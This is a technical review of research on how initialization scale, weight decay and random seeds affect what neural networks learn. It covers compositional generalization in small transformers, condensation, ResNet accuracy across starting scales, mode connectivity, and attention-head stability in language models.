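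Four anchors form 16 ordered pairs. Zhang and colleagues trained networks on the right answers for 14 of them. For the pair (3, 4), they deliberately used a wrong answer, x − 6 instead of x − 10, where x is the number before the pair. They left the remaining pair, (4, 3), out of training.

For the pair (4, 3), a network that has learned what each anchor does should answer x − 10, while one that treats a pair as the same in either order should copy x − 6 from (3, 4). If x is 50, composing the two operations gives 40 and copying gives 44.

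Zhang and colleagues describe composing as reasoning and copying as memorizing, but copying also follows a rule, because both orders of every other mirrored pair, such as (1, 2) and (2, 1), have the same answer. They point out that (4, 3) has no natural right answer. A network's answer to it shows which of two regularities the network extends to a new case.

### Two opposite meanings of gamma

Papers on this task use γ for the starting scale, but with opposite meanings. Zhang and colleagues draw the weights of a layer with d inputs from a normal distribution with standard deviation d^(−γ), so a larger γ means smaller weights, and γ = 0.5 gives the usual 1/√d. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (Ali, 2026) instead uses a standard deviation of γ/√d, so the weights grow with γ, and γ = 1 gives the usual scale.

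| Exponent (Zhang and colleagues) | Standard deviation with 400 inputs | Equivalent multiplier (Ali) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.166 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.050 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.008 | 0.17 |

A γ of 0.8 therefore means about a sixth of the usual initialization scale at this width in Zhang and colleagues' setup, but four fifths of the usual scale in Ali's.

### Answers at different scales

Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with one attention head and two to six layers. Networks with small starting weights tended to compose and answer x − 10, while those with larger starting weights tended to copy x − 6. Deep networks with still larger starting weights often failed even on the trained pairs if the numbers were in new positions.

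The researchers used three seeds and nine learning rates for every depth and scale. They kept the highest accuracy for each of the two answers and averaged it over the seeds. The best learning rates for composing and copying may differ, so these averages show which answers a network can reach at a given scale but are less informative about a typical run. The same trend appeared in GPT-2, a larger transformer design that OpenAI introduced in 2019, with four runs per setting and a narrower range of scales.

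All of these runs used a gentle weight decay of 0.01, which over a whole run would shrink a weight that received no gradient by only about a tenth. Networks can also be made to compose more often without small starting weights. In three-layer networks that started at the usual scale, with both (3, 4) and (4, 3) held out, raising either the weight decay or the learning rate increased the share of composed answers.

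### Two routes through the network

Zhang and colleagues compared the internals of a two-layer network that copied (exponent 0.5) with those of one that composed (exponent 0.8). In the copying network, the first layer's attention carried both anchors to the last position in the sequence, where the network forms its answer, and combined them into a code for the pair. This code was nearly the same for (3, 4) and (4, 3). The second layer's attention then brought in the number.

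In the composing network, the first layer's attention carried the number to the two anchors, so the network could combine it with each operation separately. The second layer's attention gathered the results at the last position.

The networks also represented results differently. In the composing network, inputs with the same answer, such as 36 − 2 − 2 and 30 + 1 + 1, produced nearly parallel activity. So did intermediate steps with the same result, such as 33 − 2 and 30 + 1. In the copying network, inputs with the same answer produced activity with little in common, which suggests that its last layer stored many separate answers.

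The composing network's number embeddings were arranged in order of value, with steps of 3 and 4 along two directions. These steps fit the task because the difference between any two operations is a sum of 3s and 4s. For example, adding 5 and subtracting 8 differ by 13, which is 3 + 3 + 3 + 4. The copying network's embeddings had no clear order.

### Condensation

Many neurons in the composing network also had nearly the same input weights. This is an example of condensation, in which many neurons' weights group into a few shared directions during training. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (Xu, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) explains how small starting weights lead to it.

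Because of permutation symmetry, all neurons in a layer follow the same equation of motion. While their weights are tiny, they turn almost independently towards that equation's stable directions. If there are only two such directions, a layer of a thousand neurons forms two groups. The two ReLU neurons that first turned the same way and later specialized are a small example of this.

For smooth activation functions, the number of directions that neurons point in early in training depends on the function's shape near zero. Tanh is nearly linear there, and its neurons form two groups that point in opposite directions. The function x·tanh(x) behaves like x² near zero, and its neurons form four groups.

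The number of groups usually grows as training continues. For example, Xu and colleagues trained 100 ReLU neurons, with initial weights that had a standard deviation of 0.0001, to fit a curve made of four ReLU pieces. The neurons first gathered in a few directions, then spread to more directions as the fit improved. A condensed ReLU network computes a function that a narrower ReLU network could also compute.

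Xu and colleagues also summarize theorems about when a very wide two-layer ReLU network leaves the lazy regime. If the weights in both layers start with a standard deviation of m^(−c), where m is the number of hidden neurons, the boundary is at c = ½, and networks with larger starting weights (c < ½) stay lazy. The usual recipe's exponent is exactly ½, so a modest change to it can put a very wide network in a different regime.

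Condensation was strongest in the transformers that composed. Zhang and colleagues measured it in the first layer's query weights, which help determine where attention goes. The embeddings could not condense in the same way, because the network has to tell the numbers apart, but they occupied few dimensions. One dimension grew first, and others followed as fitting the data required them.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a network with small starting weights becomes only as complex as the data require. Four operations, even with one exception for (3, 4), are simpler to learn than ten rules for unordered pairs. This is still a hypothesis, because condensation and composing appeared together and neither has to cause the other. Dropout offers a way to separate condensation from scale because, according to Xu and colleagues, it makes neurons condense even when their weights start at an ordinary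 scale.

### Adding weight decay to the picture

In a follow-up, *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) dropped the deliberately wrong answer and held out both (3, 4) and (4, 3), so a network could no longer copy its answer for one from the other. They varied weight decay as well as the starting scale, and call the choice of these two settings complexity control.

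Ten-layer GPT-2 networks trained with a weight decay of 0.01 showed three phases in results averaged over three seeds. The table lists the exponents used to illustrate the phases in two-layer networks.

| Starting weights | Trained pairs, new inputs | Held-out pairs | Example exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Poor | Poor | 0.2 |
| Medium | Good | Poor | 0.5 |
| Small | Good | Good | 0.8 |

In the middle phase, networks with larger starting weights often gave different answers for (3, 4) and (4, 3), while those with smaller starting weights usually gave the same wrong answer for both. Increasing weight decay moved networks through the phases in the same direction as reducing their starting weights.

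A more direct test of the mechanism blocked the attention that carried information about the second anchor. In the small-weight networks, the remaining output reflected the number after the first operation, so inputs with the same intermediate result still looked alike. Such inputs did not look alike in the medium-weight networks. This supports the claim that only the small-weight networks worked through the operations one at a time.

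From this explanation, they also predicted that a network that composes should train more slowly as more pairs break the rules, while one that stores pairs separately should be largely unaffected. To test this, they changed the answers for up to six groups of mirrored pairs and ran nine trials per setting. Networks with small starting weights took longer to train as the number of exceptions grew, while those at the usual scale took about the same time. The networks with small starting weights also learned the pairs that used the affected anchors most slowly.

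On SCAN and COGS, two more realistic tasks that test new combinations of familiar words and grammatical patterns, networks with small starting weights and strong weight decay did better than networks with larger starting weights and weak decay. Both settings changed together, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of starting scale from that of weight decay. In one experiment on COGS, both kinds of network scored above 99% on familiar patterns but differed on new ones, so ordinary test accuracy would not have shown the difference.

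Zhang and colleagues varied only the starting scale of an image generator trained on four of the eight combinations of two colors, two shapes and two sizes. At the default scale, it drew triangles for some new combinations that called for circles, but with smaller starting weights, it drew circles. They caution that settings favoring composition may also make it harder for a network to memorize facts.

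### Why small weights favor some tokens

Small starting weights can also change what a network learns first. Yao, Zhang and Xu (2025), in *An Analysis for Reasoning Bias of Language Models with Small Initialization*, trained two-layer transformers on two kinds of anchor at once. Each of ten "reasoning" anchors, numbered 11 to 20, added its own value to a number from 21 to 120. For the ten "memory" anchors, each combination of a number and two anchors had a random answer.

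With large starting weights (exponent 0.3), the networks learned both kinds at nearly the same speed and made no progress on held-out pairs of reasoning anchors. With small starting weights (exponent 0.8), they learned the reasoning anchors much faster, including the held-out pairs.

Yao and colleagues trace this to the embeddings. When the weights are tiny, the network gives every possible answer almost the same probability. The embedding of a token s then moves in the direction

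(P_s − uniform distribution) × a matrix shared by all tokens

where P_s is the distribution of right answers among the training examples that contain s. Examples with anchor 11 have an average answer of 97, and those with anchor 20 have an average of 106. The reasoning anchors' embeddings therefore soon separate. All memory anchors have the same distribution of answers, so their embeddings move together and the network cannot tell them apart at first.

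Another experiment suggests that "reasoning bias" is too broad a name. It compared two tasks with random answers, one of which drew its answers from a range that depended on the anchors. The network learned that task faster, although neither task had a rule for computing the answer. Small starting weights thus favor tokens with distinctive answers, including anchors that follow an arithmetic rule.

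Yao and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on a mixture of logic questions (PrOntoQA) and children's stories (TinyStories). The loss fell faster on the logic questions, which may be easier to predict because they are formulaic. Early in training, tokens from the logic questions also had more distinct embeddings, with an average cosine similarity of 0.12, compared with 0.53 for tokens from the stories. The experiment compares the order in which the model learns two kinds of text rather than the effects of two starting scales, so it does not show that the final mechanism depends on scale.

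### Random permutations

Ali tested how far these findings extend by replacing the arithmetic with random permutations of 16 symbols. Each of eight anchors stands for a fixed permutation. If one anchor turns symbol 3 into 11 and the next turns 11 into 5, the right answer is 5. Applying two permutations in the opposite order usually gives a different result, so a network cannot rely on copying the answer from the mirrored pair. The symbols also have no numerical order for the embeddings to reflect.

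Ali trained two-layer transformers on 45 of the 64 ordered pairs and tested them on the other 19. The experiment used six starting scales and six strengths of weight decay, with three seeds for each combination. Without weight decay, held-out accuracy was between 13% and 17% at every scale, near the 6% expected from guessing. With a decay of 0.0003 or 0.001, many networks composed. The best average accuracy was 90%, at 0.8 times the usual starting scale and a decay of 0.001. Stronger decay brought accuracy back near chance at most scales.

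A separate experiment used 12 seeds per scale, with weight decay switched on for part of training. At 1.1 times the usual scale, all 12 networks scored above 50% on held-out pairs, averaging 97%. At 0.5 times the usual scale, whether a network learned to compose depended on the random seed. Eight of the 12 scored above 50%, with some reaching 99%, and the other four scored between 18% and 27%.

The networks that composed were moderately condensed, and the most condensed ones failed. Ali used the participation ratio to measure the effective number of directions in the attention layers' value weights a fifth of the way through training. Without decay, the number averaged 42 and held-out accuracy was 14%. At a decay of 0.001, it was 33 and accuracy was 93%. At 0.01, it was 22 and accuracy was 11%.

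### When decay has to act

With the starting scale at 0.8 times the usual value, Ali then varied when weight decay was applied. Decay acted either throughout the 20,000 training steps or at four times the strength for a quarter of them, so the total decay was the same.

| Steps with weight decay | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| 0 to 5,000 | 15% |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 93% |
| 15,000 to 20,000 | 74% |
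| All | 91% |

Windows that began between steps 2,500 and 12,500 all gave accuracies between 85% and 93%. Ali's introduction lists the last window in the table as a failure, but its accuracy in the detailed results is well above chance. When Ali compressed the same total into 2,000 steps, accuracy was 10% for an early window, 85% for a middle one and 50% for a late one.

The early boundary is surprisingly sharp. Delaying a 5,000-step window of strong decay by 100 steps raised average accuracy from 15% to 61%, and delaying it by 400 steps raised it to 93%. The undelayed window and the one delayed by 400 steps differ only in whether they include steps 0 to 400 or steps 5,000 to 5,400, so either strong decay in the first 400 steps does lasting harm, or the extra 400 steps at the end are essential. A run with decay only from step 400 to step 5,000 would help distinguish these explanations.

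Ali explains the window with a simplified model that has a memorizing part and a composing part. The memorizing part uses a separate matrix for each pair and learns at a rate that doesn't depend on the starting scale. The composing part multiplies two shared matrices, so its rate is proportional to the square of the starting scale. It therefore learns about five times more slowly at 0.5 times the usual scale than at 1.1 times. In Ali's account, decay helps once the network has memorized enough for decay to suppress, provided the composing part can still grow.

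This account has gaps. Its theorem about early decay covers only windows that end within the first few hundred steps, but the window that failed lasted 5,000 steps. The model's composing part also cannot perform the task, because for a given symbol it produces the same vector for every pair of anchors, apart from size or sign, although the right answers are different symbols.

The strength of the decay is puzzling too. Under the update rule Ali gives, every schedule in the table that includes decay would shrink a weight without a gradient by only about 6%. Either this small shrinkage has a very large effect here, or the experiments used stronger decay than the rule implies.

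The advantage of middle windows held in other networks. With four layers, middle windows averaged about 50%, compared with 10% for an early window and 15% for constant decay, though the nine runs with middle windows varied widely and two stayed below 20%. Under stochastic gradient descent with momentum instead of an adaptive optimizer, a middle window gave 99%, an early one 32% and constant decay 52%. Averages can shift considerably with only three seeds per setting. Constant decay scored 91% in the main experiment but 77% when Ali repeated the same setting for the optimizer comparison.

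### What depends on the task

The window did not appear in modular addition, where weight decay also speeds up grokking. Ali found that networks with constant decay generalized after about 700 steps, while those with decay only between 10% and 60% of the way through training took about 3,500. Both eventually reached almost perfect accuracy, so the timing of decay affected only how quickly they generalized.

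The effect did not appear on SCAN either. Ali used a version in which networks see "jump" only by itself during training and must then follow commands such as "jump twice". No network got a single full test sequence right under any decay schedule. This does not contradict the SCAN results of Zhang and colleagues, who used GPT-2 and held out combinations with "turn left". Small networks may be unable to learn the composing solution for "jump", in which case changing the timing of decay would not help them find it.

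*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports that a decay of 0.01 or 0.1 helped transformers learn analogies sooner. With a decay of 1, they could still compose but never learned analogies.

Ali's results count against the advice that smaller starting weights are always better, but they don't rule out the effect Zhang and colleagues found. Ali's 12-seed comparison covers 0.5 to 1.1 times the usual scale, whereas the two-layer network that composed in the arithmetic task started at about a sixth of the usual scale. At the usual scale, arithmetic networks tended to copy or store pairs, while permutation networks could compose with suitable weight decay. The tasks also differ in their alternatives to composing, since ignoring the order of the anchors works for nearly all the arithmetic pairs but hardly ever for permutations.

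Starting scale can determine which algorithm a network learns, but its effect depends on the task and on weight decay, including when the decay is applied. In the arithmetic task, with weight decay fixed at 0.01, the starting scale determined whether GPT-2 networks could answer correctly on held-out pairs. In the permutation task, networks with the same starting scale composed or memorized depending on when weight decay was applied.

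## Image classifiers that keep or lose the effect of their starting weights

In the transformers that composed or memorized, the effect of the starting scale depended on weight decay. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues varied the optimizer, batch size and learning rate as well, and found settings in which the starting scale no longer affects an image classifier's accuracy.

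### Accuracy across 25 starting scales

The networks were ResNet-9s, nine-layer image classifiers, trained on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images. Their starting weights were set at 25 scales, from 0.1 to 2.5 times the usual one. The main experiment combined these scales with five batch sizes (16 to 256), five optimizers and ten seeds, for a total of 6,250 networks. Training lasted 300 epochs, with a learning rate that started at 0.001 and gradually fell.

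Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest of the five optimizers, is gradient descent on random batches. The second optimizer adds momentum, a running average of past gradients, to SGD. Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, and AdamW combines Adam with weight decay. Muon rescales the update to each weight matrix as a whole.

With plain SGD and batches of 128, networks at every scale classified more than 99.5% of their training images correctly. But their average accuracy on test images fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, a range of 26.5 points before rounding. The range was 4.3 points with Adam, 4.7 with AdamW and 4.0 with Muon. Adam had no weight decay in these runs, so weight decay cannot explain its small range.

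The table gives test accuracy at five of the scales, with batches of 128. The last column comes from separate runs that used SGD with a tenfold higher learning rate and a penalty on squared weights, which acts like weight decay.

| Starting scale (1 = usual) | Slow SGD | Adam | Faster SGD with weight penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 85.0% | 86.9% | 88.6% |
| 0.5 | 72.7% | 87.9% | 88.7% |
| 1 | 67.5% | 87.6% | 88.4% |
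| 1.8 | 62.0% | 86.1% | 88.4% |
| 2.5 | 58.6% | 84.5% | 88.4% |

Smaller batches weakened the effect of scale, and so did momentum, mainly when batches were small. At a batch size of 16, the range was 22.8 points with plain SGD, 10.9 with momentum and 1.6 with Adam. Randomly flipping and shifting the training images also reduced the range for SGD, to 8.3 points at a batch size of 16 and 18.9 at 128.

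Das and colleagues also tried a standard tuned recipe of SGD at a learning rate of 0.1 with momentum, weight decay and altered images. With a batch size of 128, networks reached 94.2% accuracy from both the smallest and the largest starting scale, the only two they compared. With a batch size of 16, some runs nearly diverged in the first epoch and never fully recovered, which they attribute to unstable training rather than to the starting scale.

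At the larger initialization scales, the deeper networks ResNet-56 and ResNet-110, trained with slow SGD and batches of 128, did not fit their training images, which partly explains their low test accuracy. ResNet-9 did fit its training images at large scales but still classified new ones badly.

### Why the effect fades at different speeds

Das and colleagues explain these results with three quantities that build up over training. If η is the learning rate at each step, b the batch size and λ the strength of weight decay, they are

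- gradient noise: the sum of η² over all steps, divided by b
- weight decay: λ times the sum of η
- adaptive steps: the sum of η

In the two-weight model, whose output is a·b (b is a weight here, not the batch size), the starting weights affect where training ends because gradient flow conserves the imbalance a² − b². If the weights start at 1 and 6 and the output has to become 1, the imbalance stays at −35 and the squares of the final weights add up to about 35. The smallest possible sum for that output is 2, with both weights at 1.

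Finite steps break the conservation slightly. If g is the rate at which a batch's loss rises with the output, one SGD step multiplies the imbalance by 1 − η²g². The change is small because the terms proportional to η cancel. Once the network fits the data, g averages zero across batches but is still positive or negative on individual ones. The average of g² is then inversely proportional to the batch size, which gives the first quantity.

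Weight decay multiplies the imbalance by about 1 − 2ηλ at each step. Training for 300 epochs with batches of 128 takes 93,750 steps. At a learning rate of 0.001, the finite step size alone would leave 91% of the imbalance, even if g² stayed at 1 throughout. Weight decay of 0.01 alone would leave 15%.

Adam gives the two weights different step sizes, so the terms proportional to η no longer cancel. The imbalance can then change by order η per step, which is a thousand times η² at this learning rate, but it does not have to shrink. In a simulation that started from weights of 1 and 6, Adam without batch noise moved the imbalance from −35 to about −27 and then stalled because the gradient had vanished. With batch noise, the imbalance shrank to nearly zero.

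These quantities explain why extending slow SGD from 300 to 5,000 epochs left the range of accuracy almost unchanged. The next table compares these runs with others that used SGD without weight decay. The noise values do not account for the gradual fall in the learning rate, which was absent from the 5,000-epoch runs.

| Learning rate | Batch size | Epochs | Accumulated noise | Range of test accuracy (points) |
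|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 128 | 300 | 0.0007 | 26.5 |
| 0.001 | 128 | 5,000 | 0.012 | about 26 |
| 0.001 | 16 | 300 | 0.047 | 22.8 |
| 0.01 | 128 | 300 | 0.073 | 23.8 |
| 0.001 | 16 | 5,000 | 0.78 | 21.9 |
| 0.01 | 16 | 300 | 4.7 | 9.7 |
| 0.1 | 128 | 300 | 7.3 | 8.1 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 300 | 470 | 4.5 |

The range falls as noise accumulates, with one small exception. At a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128, reaching a value of 4.7 would take about 1.9 million epochs. Five of the eight rows are based on a single seed. The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because its networks fitted only about 91% of their training images, and part of the drop in range came from the high learning rate lowering accuracy at the smallest scale from 88% to 80%.

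The weight-decay quantity predicts the range well in a similar comparison. With batches of 128, two combinations of learning rate and weight penalty that both give a value of 0.94 had ranges of 17.4 and 18.5 points. At a value of 4.7, the range was 0.9 points.

Das and colleagues prove their formulas only for linear networks and treat them as an organizing principle for ResNets. The ResNets also use batch normalization, which standardizes each channel's activity over the batch, so the length of most weight vectors hardly affects the output, but it does affect how fast they turn. A vector 25 times as long receives a gradient 1/25 the size and has to move 25 times as far to turn through the same angle. With SGD, weights that start at 2.5 times the usual scale therefore turn about 625 times more slowly at first than weights that start at 0.1 times the usual scale. This slow turning resembles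 lazy training and suggests that the networks with large starting weights fitted the images before their features changed much. The experiments did not measure the features, so this remains a guess.

### What equal accuracy leaves open

With slow SGD, the starting scale changed what the network computes, not only how quickly it learned. A network that classifies 85.0% of the test images correctly and one that classifies 58.6% correctly must disagree on at least 26.4% of them.

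Two networks can have the same accuracy and still use different algorithms. Two networks with 94.2% accuracy each get 5.8% of the images wrong, and if they fail on entirely different images, they disagree on 11.6%. Even networks that agree on every image could use different algorithms, as the ones-counter and the difference network do on XOR. The tuned recipe removed the effect of scale on accuracy, but it is not known whether it also removed the effect on mechanism.

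Averaging over ten seeds also hides any effect of the random draw. If every seed produced a different mechanism with the same accuracy, the range across scales would still be zero. Detecting such an effect requires comparing individual networks.

### A straight line between two networks

One common way to compare two trained networks is to measure the loss along the straight line between their weights. If the networks have weights A and B, each point on the line is a network with weights (1 − t)·A + t·B, where t goes from 0 to 1. The barrier is the highest loss on the line minus the average loss of the two ends. If the barrier is close to zero, the networks are linearly mode connected. The line must be straight for the test to be informative, because curved paths of low loss connect most pairs of trained networks.

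Two copies of the difference network for XOR can fail this test. Suppose neuron 1 computes ReLU(p − q) in the first copy, but neuron 2 computes it in the second. Halfway between the two copies, all the input weights are zero, so the network outputs 0 for every input and gets two of the four cases wrong. Swapping the neurons in the second copy makes the two lists of weights identical and removes the barrier.

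Swapping neurons doesn't help with the difference network and the ones-counter, because however we pair their neurons, the halfway network outputs −0.25 for one of the inputs that should give 1.

Rescaling can also create a barrier between networks that compute the same function. A ReLU neuron with an input weight of 1 and an output weight of 1 is equivalent to one with weights of 10 and 0.1. Averaging their weights gives a neuron with weights of 5.5 and 0.55, whose output is about three times too large. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that this kind of barrier can be arbitrarily high.

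### How early two copies part

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) used the test to find out when training settles on one solution. They trained an image classifier for a while, made two copies, and finished training each copy with a different random order and different random alterations of the images. They counted the copies as connected if the error rate rose by less than two percentage points along the line between them.

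All the networks copied before any training failed the test, except for a small digit classifier. Error on the line between the two copies rose to the level of random guessing, even though both had started from the same weights. Copies made later in training stayed connected. This change came after 3% of training for ResNet-20 and 1.5% for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. For two larger classifiers on ImageNet, it came after 20% for ResNet-50 and 16% for Inception-v3.

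Frankle and colleagues gave every pair of copies of the two CIFAR-10 networks a full-length training run, to check whether the result arose because copies made later had less time to drift apart. The barriers were the same.

The different image orders disturb the copies at every step. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, instead gave both copies identical batches and changed one copy only once. In ResNet-20, changing a single weight at the start was enough to produce a barrier by the end of training. The same small changes had much less effect when made just 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, it took a change of about 10% of the initialization scale to produce a barrier.

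In the two-neuron model, a tiny change can decide which neuron learns which feature because the change grows exponentially at a saddle. That explanation does not transfer directly, because Kwok and colleagues found that neither the distance between the copies nor the barrier grew exponentially over training. They leave open what drives the divergence.

Larger batches, a slower initial rise in the learning rate, and a wider, shallower network all made training less sensitive to the change. None of these removed the barrier for changes made at the start, nor did combining the last two. Adam and weight decay made training more sensitive, but they also made accuracy independent of the starting scale in ResNet-9. These findings are compatible because a training method can reach the same accuracy from every start but end with different weights each time.

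Starting from a pretrained network generally made image classifiers less sensitive to small changes, but in some language models, longer pretraining made fine-tuning more sensitive to them.

### How much relabelling explains

A barrier between two copies might mean only that the same features have ended up in different neurons. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) develops ways to undo such differences. One method reorders the neurons one layer at a time so that their weights match the other network's as closely as possible, and repeats until nothing improves. It needs no data and takes seconds to minutes, but it may miss the best ordering. ResNet-50 has about 10^55,109 possible orderings, and finding the best one is computationally intractable in general.

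With these methods, Ainsworth and colleagues found ResNets that had no barrier between them after relabelling, even though they were trained on CIFAR-10 from different random weights. They took this as support for a conjecture by Entezari and colleagues that most networks trained with SGD are connected after relabelling. They also constructed networks that no relabelling connects, so the property depends on how training reaches a solution as well as on the architecture.

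The result also depends on width. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, report that removing the barrier required ResNet-20 networks 32 times as wide as normal and VGG-16 networks four times as wide. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, report that the barriers for ResNet-20 remain large after relabelling at normal and double width. So for networks of ordinary width, the known methods do not explain the seed's effect as only a relabelling of units.

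At larger widths, relabelling does reveal something the networks share. Kiss and colleagues took a network 16 times the normal width and moved its weights a tenth of the way towards those of a relabelled partner. Test accuracy rose by 0.18 percentage points on average, but it did not rise when they moved the weights the same distance in a random direction or towards a partner they had not relabelled.

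Relabelling did not reduce the barriers between the copies that Kwok and colleagues had separated with a tiny change. They conclude that the copies probably compute different functions, but acknowledge that a better matching method might find a low barrier. They have other evidence that the copies differ in more than their labels. The more the copies' hidden activity differed, the more accurate their averaged predictions were, as expected if the copies made different mistakes. This shows that the copies give different answers, but not which features or algorithms changed.

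### Barriers and mechanisms

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, argue that a barrier which relabelling cannot remove is a sign of different mechanisms. They define two networks as having the same mechanism if they are insensitive to the same changes in the input. To test the idea, they added a small box to CIFAR-10 images, whose position gave away the class. A network trained on these images lost much of its accuracy when the box moved at random, while a network trained on the original images did not. A barrier remained between the two networks even after relabelling, although a curved path of low loss was easy to find.

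Those networks differed because of their training data, so the experiment does not show that changing the seed has the same effect. The definition also misses some differences in algorithm. The ones-counter and the difference network would count as the same mechanism because both depend on p and q, even though there is a barrier between them.

A low barrier is even weaker evidence, because Ito and colleagues showed that very wide networks can be nearly connected without any relabelling. For ResNet-20 at 32 times the normal width, the accuracy barrier was 2.7 points without relabelling and 5.1 points with it. Rescaling the outputs, which changes how confident a classifier is but not which class it chooses, also nearly eliminated the loss barrier.

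They explain this by showing that the halfway network behaves like an average of the two originals. At layer ℓ, its activity is close to (½)^ℓ times the sum of the two networks' activities. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) describes this as two computations running almost independently inside the merged network.

Two XOR networks with four hidden neurons each can use different algorithms and still average into a network that is exactly right once its output is doubled. Suppose network A uses neurons 1 and 2 for the difference network, network B uses neurons 3 and 4 for the ones-counter, and all their other weights are zero. Halfway between A and B, every weight is half its original value. Each neuron's input and output weights have both halved, so it contributes a quarter of what it did before. The merged network therefore outputs a quarter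 of A's answer plus a quarter of B's, which is half the right answer in all four cases.

In trained networks, this kind of merging works only if the weight matrices use relatively few directions, so that the two computations interfere little with each other. Ito and colleagues found that merging failed when they weakened weight decay. Weight decay can therefore lower the barrier between two wide networks without making their mechanisms more alike.

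## Language models trained from different random seeds

The image classifier results showed that two equally accurate networks may not work the same way. Researchers have looked inside language models more directly, but they have mostly kept the initialization scale fixed and changed only the seed.

A seed often changes more than the starting weights. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds nine training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, making ten seeds per size with the original run. Each seed sets both the starting weights and the contents of the training batches. The software shuffles documents before cutting them into sequences, so changing the seed changes the sequences themselves as well as their order. Any difference between two models trained from different seeds could therefore come from the starting weights or the training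 data.

Starting weights and data order can both matter. Frankle and colleagues made copies of an image classifier diverge by changing only the order and alterations of the images. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Dodge and colleagues (2020) concluded that starting weights and data order contribute equally to differences in performance among fine-tuned language models.

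### Matching heads between refits

Each attention layer of a transformer contains several heads. For each token, every head computes its own attention weights over that token and the earlier ones, and these weights add up to 1. Many published circuits are lists of attention heads.

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) asked whether training the same model design on the same data with different seeds produces the same attention heads. They trained 1,210 GPT-like models in 26 configurations. Twenty-four configurations had two, four or eight layers, and each was trained with 50 different seeds. The other two were versions of the 12-layer GPT-2 small, each trained with five seeds. All runs of a configuration had the same initialization scale, but the researchers do not say whether the order of the training text changed along with the starting weights.

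Head numbers are no use for the comparison, because swapping two heads in a layer leaves the function unchanged. Bali and colleagues therefore matched heads by their attention weights:

1. Run two refits on the same prompt and record each head's attention weights in a table, with one row per token.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between a head's table in one refit and a head's table in the other, and average it over 100 prompts.
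3. For each head in the first refit, keep the highest average among all the heads in the same layer of the second.
4. Average these best matches over all the other refits.

A score of 1 means that every other refit has a head with the same attention pattern. Unrelated heads can still score above zero. Suppose one head always attends to the previous token and another always attends to the first token. On a three-token prompt, their patterns match for the first token, which can only attend to itself, and for the second, whose previous token is the first. Their similarity is therefore 0.67. On a ten-token prompt, it is 0.2. Bali and colleagues found that scores fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, and part of that fall may come from this shrinking overlap between unrelated heads.

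The score also lets several heads match the same head in another refit. If one refit has three previous-token heads and another has only one, all three can score 1. A high score therefore shows that a kind of head recurs across refits, but not that each refit has the same number of them.

### The dip in the middle layers

In a model with eight layers and eight heads per layer, the average score fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose towards the end. The other deep configurations had a similar dip. In models with 8 or 12 layers, the least stable layer was usually between 40% and 80% of the way through the network. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models.

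Some middle-layer heads might have moved to a different layer instead of disappearing. Bali and colleagues checked this by letting a head match any head in the other refit. The scores rose only slightly, as expected with more candidates. Most of the best matches were still in the same layer, although middle-layer heads more often matched heads in neighbouring layers.

Heads within a middle layer were also the least similar to one another, which may explain part of the dip. If all the heads in a layer do nearly the same thing, almost any head in the other refit is a good match, but a distinctive head has a good match only if the other refit contains its particular counterpart.

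Weight decay made the attention heads more repeatable. Bali and colleagues trained each configuration both with Adam and no weight decay, and with AdamW and a decay of 0.1. With weight decay, repeatability scores rose clearly in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the attention-only models, but rose little in the 2- and 4-layer models with the usual feed-forward layers. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, hardly changed in most configurations.

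The smaller models used the same learning rate with both optimizers, so any difference between their results can be attributed to the optimizer. GPT-2 small used a learning rate of 0.00005 with Adam and 0.0001 with AdamW, so its improvement could come from the change in optimizer, the change in learning rate, or both.

Bali and colleagues tried weight decay because layers with larger query weights tended to have less stable heads. The correlation between query weight size and head stability was negative in all 18 configurations with four or more layers, though it ranged from −0.03 to −0.96 and each value comes from only 4 to 12 layers. The decay was strong enough to matter. It alone would shrink a weight to a few percent of its starting value over the roughly 390,000 steps used to train the smaller models. The link between smaller weights and more stable heads fits the result of Theiss and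 colleagues that the versions of a function with the smallest weights can have the same internal structure, but their result concerns much simpler networks.

### Unstable heads and a steadier sum

An unstable head would matter less for interpretability if the model barely used it. To measure how much the model relies on each head, Bali and colleagues switched off one head at a time and recorded the rise in perplexity. Within each layer, they then correlated the heads' importance with their stability. The correlations became more negative in later layers, so they concluded that unstable heads grow more important with depth.

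The evidence that the most important heads are generally the hardest to reproduce is weak. The paper describes the correlations as small and somewhat noisy. With eight heads in a layer, a correlation must exceed about 0.7 in absolute value to be unlikely to arise by chance. The trend across layers is more informative than any single correlation, but it doesn't establish a general pattern.

The residual stream, the running sum that each transformer layer reads from and adds its output to, was more stable across seeds than the heads were. Different sets of heads can add up to a similar total, much as neurons with different angles can add up to the same linear function. This would help explain why models trained from different seeds make similar predictions even when their heads differ.

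However, the numbers for heads and the residual stream are not directly comparable. Bali and colleagues compared heads by their attention weights and the stream by centered kernel alignment, which correlates two models' tables of similarities between inputs. Theiss and colleagues showed that these tables can agree even when the networks compute different functions. The stream's stability is therefore evidence that the models arrange information similarly, but not that they use the same algorithm.

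### Two heads or three

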